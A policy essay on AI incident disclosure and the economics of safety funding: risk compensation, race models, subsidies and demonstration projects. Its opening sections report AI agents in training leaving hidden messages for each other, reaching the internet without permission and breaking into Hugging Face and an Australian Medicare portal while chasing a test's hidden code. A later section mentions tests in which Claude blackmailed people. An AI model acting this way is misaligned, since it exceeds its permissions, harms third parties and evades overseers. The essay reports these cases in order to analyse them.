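In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The trouble started on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the system agents could install software from. The agents weren't supposed to communicate. On 26 May, an agent that had no internet access got Artifactory to contact an outside address for it. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but their significance was not clear to the leaders who later had to respond. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory. Security staff opened an incident the next day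 and rebuilt the system, which also erased the agents' messages. Testing then resumed.

The agents soon had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents that were stuck searched other companies' computers for answers, and from 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. Most of them already had the code they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

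Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day it linked its agents to the break-in. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to OpenAI's own presentation, the company discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

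OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, but the rest came out in stages. On 28 July, it updated its first statement, OpenAI (2026), to add that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had published its own technical account by 29 July, when Fortune (2026) reported on it. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. Outsiders learned only then that the company had missed warning signs weeks before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

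METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the warning signs in May, as well as the week after 13 July, when the agents got into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those periods.

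The other incident began when OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. On 18 June, after failing to get data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The prime minister announced it on 24 September. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the tabled documents support June.)

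| Event in 2026 | Happened | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI disclosed it | Time to discover | Time from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | From 12 May | Late May (one team) | 5 August (message board), 26 August (early sighting) | About 2 weeks | About 10 to 13 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
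| Access to Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for up to two-thirds of the 84 days before the email. Pressure to disclose faster would not have shortened that period, because somebody first had to search the logs. One team saw the May activity quickly, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it or other developers who might have checked their own systems.

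The government was responsible for some of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The agency took five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. Meanwhile, an official planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement.

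On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. News coverage quoted in the tabled emails gave the deadlines as six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need minor investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", and that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these as soon as possible. The Medicare incident would be one of these cases, so OpenAI might not have disclosed it any sooner under the new framework.

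Three rows about one company can't support an industry average. All three events also eventually came to light. Incidents that a company never discloses have no disclosure date to record, so measurements like these understate the typical delay.

### Why companies keep findings private

The most ordinary reason for not publishing a result is the work it takes to write up. A result good enough to guide a decision inside a company needs more experiments, checking and legal review before it can become a paper. The OpenAI researcher who defended the company's record also said that it rewards staff more for putting safety measures into products than for publishing. The extra work and smaller reward probably account for much of the unpublished research, and many of those findings may be minor.

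Companies have a stronger competitive motive to withhold a finding when it improves the product, as with the more reliable safeguards in Project B. They do not always withhold such findings from everyone, though. Some exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

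The best evidence on this motive comes from self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data* (April 2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving-car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Companies rarely share these records, although doing so could make every company's cars safer. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than public knowledge. The datasets were also expensive to prepare and contained so much know-how that sharing them even between teams in the same company caused political trouble.

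Twelve interviews can reveal motives but are too few to show how common they are. The parallel with cars also fits research on everyday reliability better than research on rare disasters. Safer cars sell because passengers care about crashes, but AI customers, as Trout pointed out, notice everyday errors and not small differences in catastrophic risk. The desire for a competitive edge is therefore a weaker explanation for secrecy about rare disasters.

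Even when a finding has no commercial use, a company may withhold it to protect its reputation. A company that publishes a worrying test result may look worse than a competitor that never ran the test. Former Google DeepMind staff described this concern about Gemini. A policy of publishing problems only alongside solutions would similarly keep problems unpublished until they had solutions.

Disclosure can also expose companies to legal risk. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good economic reasons to keep detailed logs private, since the logs may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. When they wrote, AI developers faced nearly 30 lawsuits over copyright alone. The Medicare incident has made the risk more concrete. According to KBIA, the Australian inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over an intrusion the company itself reported.

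Finally, some findings could help an attacker, and a responsible company would withhold those. But a company can also use this risk as an excuse to withhold other findings. When it lists both public safety and intellectual property as grounds for redaction, a reader cannot tell which was the reason for removing a particular paragraph. Someone with access to the full document would have to check.

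### Embarrassing findings that companies did publish

Companies disclose more than these motives would suggest. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people in staged scenarios. In other tests it published, Claude took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems, when they appeared to be doing wrong. Much of the press coverage was hostile. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored some released models on their written reasoning during training, which may teach a model to hide what it intends to do. OpenAI fixed the fault and said it had found no clear evidence of damage.

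Publishing findings like these does a company some harm, but it can also earn the company credit for honesty and attract researchers. Odd behaviour in an artificial test may be easier to publish than a failure that harmed a customer. Still, publishing such findings is hard to reconcile with a general policy of suppressing bad news.

The Hugging Face report is mixed evidence about how much developers withhold. The victim had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. But OpenAI voluntarily published the agents' private reasoning and revealed that attempts to get around restrictions had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It also disclosed that a team had seen the warning signs in May, which no outsider could have discovered. These details are the most useful part of the report for other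 developers, who can look for the same signs during training.

The Medicare notice came late, but there is no sign that OpenAI sent it because someone else had discovered the intrusion. The Australian agencies had not detected it and might never have known about it without OpenAI's email.

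## Checking that more safety knowledge would lower risk

A grant can lead to a useful published finding while barely reducing risk. The developer might have done the research anyway, in which case the money changed nothing. Or the finding might make developers confident enough to build and release stronger models sooner, which offsets some of the reduction in risk. Evaluators therefore have to ask what would have happened without the programme and how developers will respond to it.

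The two answers multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the research a grant pays for would not otherwise have been done, and that developers offset 30% of the resulting safety gain by moving faster. The programme then delivers 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the benefit its sponsors might claim. If developers offset more than 100% of the gain, the programme would raise risk.

The essay *notes on risk compensation* (2024) explains why the order of decisions matters. If a developer settles its plans first and outsiders then add safety research, all of that research adds to the developer's own safety work. If the outsiders go first, the developer can do less safety work of its own, build a more capable system, or both. Economists call the first response crowding out and the second risk compensation. Real decisions fall between these two cases, because companies take time to adjust.

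### What would have happened anyway

Additionality is the share of a public payment that adds to what would have been spent without it. Suppose a developer planned to spend $40 million on safety research, receives a $10 million grant and ends up spending $44 million. Additionality is 40%, because the grant raised spending by only $4 million and the developer moved $6 million of its own money to something else. In Tsoy's model, business customers similarly cut back on safety training when their provider does more.

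Crowding out can affect several companies at once. If a university publishes a method that three developers were each about to work out for themselves, all three save money. Avoiding the duplicated work has some value, but it doesn't make anyone safer than they would have been a few months later without the university's work.

Time also matters when the payment is for releasing existing results. If a paper is under a six-month embargo, paying for its immediate release only makes it public six months earlier. That might be worth a lot if another developer is about to start a training run that the paper would change, and very little otherwise.

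In other fields, evaluators can estimate additionality by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. There are too few frontier developers for that comparison, so the estimate has to rest on the company's budgets, earlier projects and existing staff plans, and the company controls most of that information.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, some people who follow safety funding have argued that additionality is lower than it looks, even for work no company has planned. Visible failures prompt companies to spend more on safety and governments to consider rules. A grant that prevents small, visible failures also removes this pressure, so it may only replace work that the next failure would have prompted. In the worst case, developers see few warning signs until a model is so capable that nobody can contain its first serious failure.

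One reply is that plenty of safety work does not remove the warning signs. Long-term alignment research and research on how to verify a treaty do not change how often today's agents break into other companies' computers. Dangerous-capability evaluations and published incident records make the signs easier to see without hurting anyone. The argument also assumes that people learn from incidents, which they do unreliably. One team at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in, and it happened anyway. Nobody has measured how much safety spending the break-in has prompted, so the argument justifies preferring some projects over others, but not letting accidents happen.

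### Why people use safer systems more dangerously

The classic evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, although there is strong evidence of it in NASCAR racing. *notes on risk compensation* gives two reasons not to dismiss it. Drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a short study would miss the change in their driving. Drivers would also obviously take more care if the law banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest.

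The essay uses a simple model to show how large the effect could be. Outsiders have done an amount of safety work S, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. Its expected benefit is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls with capability C and rises with safety work S. The second is what the developer gains if nothing goes wrong, where k measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If S is greater than k, the developer's best choice is C = S − k.

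If k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−1/2), or 61%. Doubling S to 4 would raise that chance to 78% if the developer kept C at 1. But the developer's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers the chance to 47%, so the extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

This result holds only if the developer always has more to gain from a stronger system. If a shortage of chips, money or customers kept C at 1, the developer could not respond and the chance would rise to 78%. The effect is large only where fear of an accident keeps developers well below what they could otherwise deploy. A commenter on the essay called this "meaningful restraint" and saw no sign of it in AI. The essay's author mostly agreed about the systems of 2024 but expected restraint, and therefore risk compensation, to grow as systems became more valuable and more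 dangerous.

Even so, competition seems to push developers toward release more than it restrains them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. It also found only limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work over the long term. But developers can hold back one model and not another. Safeguards against biological misuse that several companies added in 2025 may have allowed them to release models they would otherwise have held back.

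### How a race uses up part of the gain

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem for three competing companies. At full speed, the race from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. Each company puts 50% of its computing power into making models stronger and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

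The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year, for example, gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In the model, the hazard at any moment is

(danger from models in use + danger from training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

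Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero and grows by 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. The stock grows with time, not with capability, so a company that moves faster has less safety knowledge when it reaches a given level of capability.

Gan then varies the yield of safety research, meaning how much knowledge each month of it adds.

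| Yield, compared with the baseline | Catastrophe probability if companies keep to 50% | Share of computing power they actually put into capability | Catastrophe probability after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% (the maximum) | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 44.0% |

If safety research became 1.25 times as productive and the companies didn't change their speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would race faster, so it would fall only to 66%. Across the three higher levels of productivity, the faster racing offsets 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

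The companies speed up because delay has become less valuable to them. A racing company waits another month only if doing so cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Nearly all of that threshold, 0.075, is there because waiting lowers the company's chance of winning the market. When safety research is more productive, each month of waiting removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but less hazard remains. Near the baseline, the second effect is slightly stronger, so another month of waiting removes less hazard in total.

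The first row of the table shows that companies can also respond to more safety knowledge by slowing down. When safety research is only three-quarters as productive as in the baseline, waiting achieves so little that the companies race as fast as they can. Raising the yield from there to the baseline lowers the probability of catastrophe by 14 percentage points, compared with 11 if they had kept to 50% throughout. In this model, if safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so it would not be worth requiring even under a rule that bound every company.

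The speed of the race still matters. With the same modest safety research, a common rule that set the best pace for the three companies together would stretch the race to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%. But the rule would almost stop capability research, and it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing that for years. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the probability would be 47%, close to the 44% from doubling the yield of safety research without any rule.

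### Publishing findings and fixing a safety budget

Gan distinguishes between publishing capability findings, publishing safety findings and requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety. Publishing capability findings slows the race most. If every company published them all at once, no company could get ahead, so moving faster would not win customers from rivals. Each company's research would also move everyone forward together, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own gain from finishing sooner. The companies would slow to the pace of the common rule.

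Real releases would fall far short of this ideal. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best work has a reason to speed up again. The published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include, and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

Publishing safety findings doesn't change the contest between companies. Gan does not simulate it separately, but the closest case is the higher yield in the table, where everybody learns faster and then gives up part of the gain. A fixed safety budget lowers risk through the same stock of knowledge, without requiring anyone to publish. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% multiplies the rate of learning by only about 1.6, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. The companies then put all their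 remaining computing power into capability, leaving none for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%.

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan also assumed the 18 months, the number of companies and the 50% share, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would settle on that share. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would produce a 50% share. The study is also a single-author working paper, so its figure of 26% to 34% should not become a standard discount for safety grants.

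The model also fixes each company's safety effort in advance, so its figures cover only changes in speed, not crowding out. A company free to cut its own safety research after receiving help could offset more of the benefit.

### Which developer to support

The race model treats its three companies as identical, but real companies differ, and a funder has to choose among them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines that choice. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A subsidy makes computing power cheaper for one developer or for all of them.

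Cheaper computing power for identical developers can raise or lower safety, depending on how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance improves. If doubling the computing power used for both performance and safety makes a system safer overall, a general subsidy helps. If performance grows faster than safety, the subsidy does harm, because developers use the extra computing power to build a system they cannot make equally safe.

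A very large subsidy to a single developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because it puts that developer so far ahead that it can stop worrying about its rivals and spend heavily on safety. But smaller subsidies to the same developer can raise the chance of disaster, since they increase its performance without ending the competition. A pilot programme is therefore a poor guide to a large one, because the two could have opposite effects.

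When one developer is better than its rival at producing performance, the choice of which to help again depends on the trade-off between performance and safety. If the trade-off is moderately strong, helping the better developer is safer, because a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. If the trade-off is very strong, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing neither is best. If it is weak and each developer could independently cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is safer, because falling further behind would push it to cut corners on safety.

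In the model, subsidizing the more cautious developer lowers risk when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the two developers differ only a little, the subsidy can raise risk. If one developer is more cautious only because it fears a disaster more, it is often better to help the less fearful one. A lead makes that developer feel less pressure to cut safety, while the fearful one is unlikely to sacrifice much safety to catch up.

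Jensen and colleagues solved the model at many combinations of inputs and kept the claims that held at all of them, so these results are numerical patterns, not theorems. The subsidy also buys computing power that a developer can freely divert to performance. A grant that pays only for a published safety study leaves less to divert, though it still frees up some of the developer's own budget. The results therefore count most strongly against general support for a favoured company, such as cheap computing power with no conditions.

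### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Sharing a finding with every competitor avoids the problem of choosing one, but it can create another problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's utility by an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity.

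In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the chance that each use of the most powerful version causes a disaster is varied. If the chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back until they know more. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but if it catches up, both states use the most powerful version. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A shared safety method that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk of disaster, because two states that had been waiting would now go ahead. Further improvements would lower the risk again, because both states would already be using the most powerful version at every stage.

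The *Safety Not Guaranteed* abstract describes safety improvements in such cases as "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". The percentages depend on chosen inputs and on the assumption that the two states settle on the least dangerous of their possible strategies. But the pattern matches the simpler model of a single developer. Safety knowledge can do harm when it removes the reason for holding back, but it helps when nobody is holding back anyway.

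In one respect, bitter rivals are therefore better candidates for shared safety knowledge than friendly ones, because they are more likely to be using the dangerous version already. Making that version safer is then more likely to help. Reducing hostility is never harmful in the model, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may be a better policy than trying to change who is ahead.

Their results on laggards also depend on hostility. A state that is behind, desperate and capable enough to have a chance will gamble on technology it does not understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more careful. A state that is far behind or less desperate will stay out of the race, and helping it catch up may bring it in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people, recruited mainly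 in South Africa and Poland, who raced each other in pairs. The participants were playing a game, not running a company, but the experiment is some evidence that the desperate laggard's behaviour is not just a product of the mathematics.

Knowing how capable a rival is can matter as much as knowing how to be safe. According to Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu and others found that publicly revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Published evaluation results might therefore calm a company that had overestimated its rivals, or alarm one that learned it was losing.

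### Where more knowledge helps most

New safety knowledge lowers risk most reliably when developers cannot respond by speeding up, for example because they already deploy everything they can or because a rule that binds all of them fixes the pace. The effect is less certain when a company is holding back a finished model because it isn't safe enough, since a new safeguard may simply lead to its release. The release may still be worthwhile, but much of the benefit would come from the product, and customers can pay for that.

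This suggests funding work on models that companies will release anyway, but companies are also most likely to do that work themselves. Research on systems several years away is less likely to replace work that companies would have done, but it may later give developers the confidence to build those systems sooner. A funder can rarely avoid both problems, so a project on current models needs a stronger case that companies wouldn't do the work themselves, and a project on distant systems needs a stronger case that it won't speed up their development.

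Findings that reveal danger, such as evaluation results and incident records, are less likely than a new safeguard to encourage a release, and they can stop one. They also help when companies disagree about the risk. The company most likely to press ahead is the one that has underestimated the risk, and shared evidence may bring its estimate closer to everyone else's.

Overestimating a safeguard does the most damage, because developers respond to how safe they believe a method is. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk from each use of a model, but the developer thinks it removes 90%. If the developer then expands use tenfold, it will believe total risk is unchanged when it has risen fivefold. If the safeguard really removed 90% and the developer thought it removed only half, the developer would double use, and total risk would fall by 80%. Funders who pay for a new safeguard should therefore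 also pay someone else to test it.

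## Does the case for demonstration projects carry over to frontier training?

Governments have long paid part of the cost of large energy projects so that other companies can learn from them. Like those projects, a frontier training run is expensive, has an uncertain outcome, and lets developers learn things they cannot learn from small tests. Anyone who wants public money for training runs can therefore use a well-developed economic argument, but that argument depends on certain conditions and has a mixed record.

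### Why nobody wants to build the first plant

A demonstration project is a first full-scale installation of a technology, built partly with public money so that others can learn from it. Hart (2017), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, sets out the usual case for such projects in clean energy. Components that work separately may interfere with each other at full size, and one failure can shut down a whole power plant. Small prototypes don't reveal these problems, so somebody has to build a full-size plant. Competitors can then copy the design and operating procedures without paying for the mistakes. Patents protect the first builder less than they do in medicine, because engineers can work around them more easily.

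Suppose the first plant of a new type costs $900 million and earns $700 million over its life, so its builder loses $200 million. The lessons from building it reduce the cost of each later plant to $600 million, so four companies that build afterwards gain $100 million each. The five plants together produce a net gain of $200 million, but each company would rather wait for another to build first. A subsidy of just over $200 million would persuade a company that expects nobody else to build. A company that expects a rival to go first would hold out for more than $300 million, because it would give up the $100 million it could gain by waiting.

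The argument for a subsidy depends on four conditions:

- Private investors will not pay for the project by themselves.
- Its lessons reach companies that didn't build it.
- The technology is worth having, counting its effects on everyone.
- Public support can end, either because later projects pay for themselves or because the technology has failed.

### Waiting for a neighbour's well

Oil companies with adjoining leases have a similar reason to wait. A well may turn out dry, but it also reveals something about the rock under neighboring leases. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico sold between 1954 and 1980. Even among tracts that produced oil or gas, revenue varied widely, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of about 4.5.

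Suppose two companies hold neighbouring tracts, each with a 40% chance of containing oil worth $30 million. A well costs $10 million, and either both tracts have oil or neither does. A company that drills first expects to make $2 million. If it waits for its neighbour's result, it drills only when there is oil and expects to make $8 million. So both wait, even though either could expect to profit by drilling immediately.

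Hendricks and Porter modelled this as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by waiting but each hopes the other will give in first. Models of companies acting separately fit the actual drilling better than models of companies cooperating. In a summary of the research, Porter noted that companies never drilled a third of the tracts and that drilling increased as the five-year leases neared expiry. His early results also suggested that companies would have gained by coordinating their plans.

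Entrepreneurs in poor countries face the problem in another form. Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, start from the observation that nobody knows in advance whether a country can profitably produce cut flowers, footballs or software. Whoever tries it first finds out for everyone, and imitators soon arrive. In their model, the cost of making one unit is

c = bw ÷ θ

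where b is the labour needed at best, w is the wage, and θ is productivity, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The entrepreneur must spend bw on setting up before she learns θ. If the product is profitable, she then has the market to herself for T years, after which anyone can enter.

Suppose bw is $50, the product sells for $100 and she can make one unit a year. Half of all ventures fail because their unit cost turns out to exceed $100. Counting failures as zero profit, the average profit is 50 − 50 × ln 2, or about $15 a year. Ignoring interest and changes in wages, she needs 3.3 years without competition to recover her $50. If imitators arrive after two years, she expects to lose $19, so she does not try, even though the country might have used her discovery for decades.

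Hausmann and Rodrik conclude that governments should encourage more ventures at the start and then make the high-cost ones close. They think South Korea and Taiwan needed to offer pioneers protection and cheap credit, and suggest that Latin American governments often gave similar support without later making high-cost ventures close. Their reasoning supports a subsidy only where imitators quickly take away the pioneer's advantage.

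### What happened when governments paid

The best-known study of American projects, *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991), is discouraging. It examined six federal programmes: supersonic aircraft, communications satellites, the space shuttle, breeder reactors (which produce nuclear fuel as well as electricity), solar cells and synthetic fuels. In an interview (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen said that only the satellite programme's benefits had exceeded its costs, though she also considered the solar programme a technical success.

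Cohen called the other four projects failures because officials learned that they wouldn't work and carried on anyway. She did not object to the lack of a commercial pay-off, since a project can be useful by showing that something won't work. By the mid-1970s it was clear that the United States would not soon have a commercial breeder industry, but work on the Clinch River reactor continued for another eight years. The project had contractors all over the country, and members of Congress wanted to keep the jobs. According to Hart, it ran for 14 years and cost more than $5 billion without producing a finished reactor. Its rising costs also led the government to cut back research on breeder technology, so the demonstration reduced the amount people learned.

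Later researchers judged the synthetic fuels programme more favourably. It spent about $2 billion and missed its targets, partly because oil prices fell. But in a 2014 reassessment that Hart describes, Laura Diaz Anadon and Gregory Nemet found that it had shown the viability of technologies that companies used over the next two decades. Studies that stop when funding ends can therefore miss some of the benefits.

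In *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018) assembled a sample of 511 demonstration projects in nine areas, including nuclear power, wind, steel, cement and carbon capture. An earlier working paper with the same title lists four circumstances that deter private investors: the investor keeps little of the benefit, the investment is large and indivisible, the technology is unproven, and the future market is uncertain. Nemet and colleagues recommend that governments put learning first, increase the size of projects in steps, involve companies, spread the findings widely and plan for markets that may change.

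Nearly every project in the sample with available data received public money, and Hart reports a median public share of 64%. We can't tell from that figure how many projects would have gone ahead with less public money. Nemet (2023), in *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, found no statistically clear trend in the private share from one project to the next, though it should rise if public support tapered off as a technology matured. He also cites a follow-up study of carbon capture in which each extra million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%, which is a good reason to start small.

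An older RAND study by Baer, Johnson and Merrow, *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, likewise found that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially likely to run into difficulty. But a smaller public share does not guarantee success. Hart examined 53 projects that the US Energy Department began between 2009 and 2011, with a median federal share of 50%. By June 2017, companies had completed 28 of them and 14 had ended early. Hart counts the willingness to stop bad projects as an improvement on the 1970s, although seven of the ten carbon-capture projects were among those that ended early.

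The most recent American programme began by trying to fix these problems. In December 2021, the Energy Department created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations. Companies generally had to pay at least half of each project's cost, and the office could stop a project at the end of each phase. Congress provided about $27 billion for large demonstrations, and by November 2025 the office had committed more than $18 billion of it to about 100 projects, according to GAO's *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

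In 2025 the new administration decided to review these awards. In May it announced that it was ending 24 of them, worth more than $3.7 billion, as Axios' *Energy Department scuttles $3.7B in clean-energy projects* (2025) reported. By November the total had reached 35 projects worth up to $6.4 billion. The department said that some were too expensive or did not fit its priorities, but it gave GAO no analysis of how they had failed its standards. The office also shrank from 285 staff to 42 and lost everyone who carried out independent assessments. GAO could not tell whether anyone would keep collecting and sharing the lessons.

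The uncertainty continued in 2026. *Continued uncertainty* (2026), by the environmental group CATF, compares the department's April list of awards to keep or modify with two October 2025 lists of threatened awards, which covered the whole department, not only the demonstrations office. The April list did not address 364 of the 648 awards on the earlier lists. *Report documents $12B in DOE project cancellations* (Marshall, 2026) describes former officials' complaints that the department had stopped communicating with hundreds of recipients.

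Officials kept Clinch River going after the evidence had turned against it, and later officials stopped many newer projects, most of them before they could produce any evidence. Both outcomes are bad for learning, and a funder of AI research would face the same danger. It therefore makes sense to choose projects that can produce something useful within one or two budget years.

### When using a technology reveals its harms

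Going first can also teach society what damage a technology does. Economists have built several models of this for AI, with different conclusions about how quickly to proceed.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may later prove dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up. The best course is to adopt slowly at first. If the potential damage is large and grows with productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

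In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators discover harms from real use, so delaying adoption also delays the discovery. That generally favours faster adoption, particularly if users can stop when something goes wrong.

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles examine pre-release testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They find that neither compulsory testing nor a regulator's approval is enough to produce the best outcome. If tests are inexpensive, combining compulsory tests with liability for harm comes close to that outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the damage they might cause.

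A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the conclusions differ. A technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage a year. Using it without knowing whether it does this damage loses $2 billion a year on average. The table covers two years and assumes that if the first year provides something to learn from, the answer is known in the second.

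| How society learns about the harm | Decision in the first year | Expected result over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | Wait | +$7bn |
| Time alone reveals it | Adopt everywhere | +$5bn |
| Only use reveals it, and users can stop | Wait | $0 |
| Only use reveals it, and users can stop | Adopt everywhere | +$5bn |
| Only use reveals it, and users can stop | Adopt in a tenth of the economy | +$6.8bn |
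| Only use reveals it, and users cannot stop | Adopt everywhere | −$4bn |
| Only use reveals it, and users cannot stop | Adopt in a tenth of the economy | +$5.9bn |
| A $1bn test reveals it before release | Test, then adopt if harmless | +$13bn |

Waiting is best when the harm will become apparent over time even if nobody uses the technology. If the harm becomes apparent only through use, waiting reveals nothing, and a small release in this example provides as much information as a large one while doing much less damage. A reliable test is better than either waiting or a small release because society can start using the technology immediately if it is harmless.

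Real tests are less reliable. If the test missed the harm half the time, the value in the last row would fall to $8.5 billion if users could stop, which would still be the best result. If they couldn't stop, it would fall to $4 billion, and releasing the technology to a tenth of the economy would be better.

Each of these ways of learning probably applies to frontier AI. Misuse often becomes visible only after release, tests find some dangers beforehand, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. But none of this supports paying somebody to train a larger model, because the useful information comes from testing and limited use, and developers can already do more of both with the models they have.

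### A training run against the four conditions

One part of the energy argument carries over well. A large model can behave in ways that smaller ones did not, just as a power plant can fail in ways that its prototype did not. Hart thought that information technology was different, because companies such as Google could let willing customers try unfinished products without much harm if they failed. That was reasonable in 2017, but it applies better to a search engine than to agents that can break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

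The condition about private finance fails badly, however, because investors were plainly willing to pay for frontier training in 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites an expectation that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and puts the projected cost of the year's leading training run at $0.5 billion.

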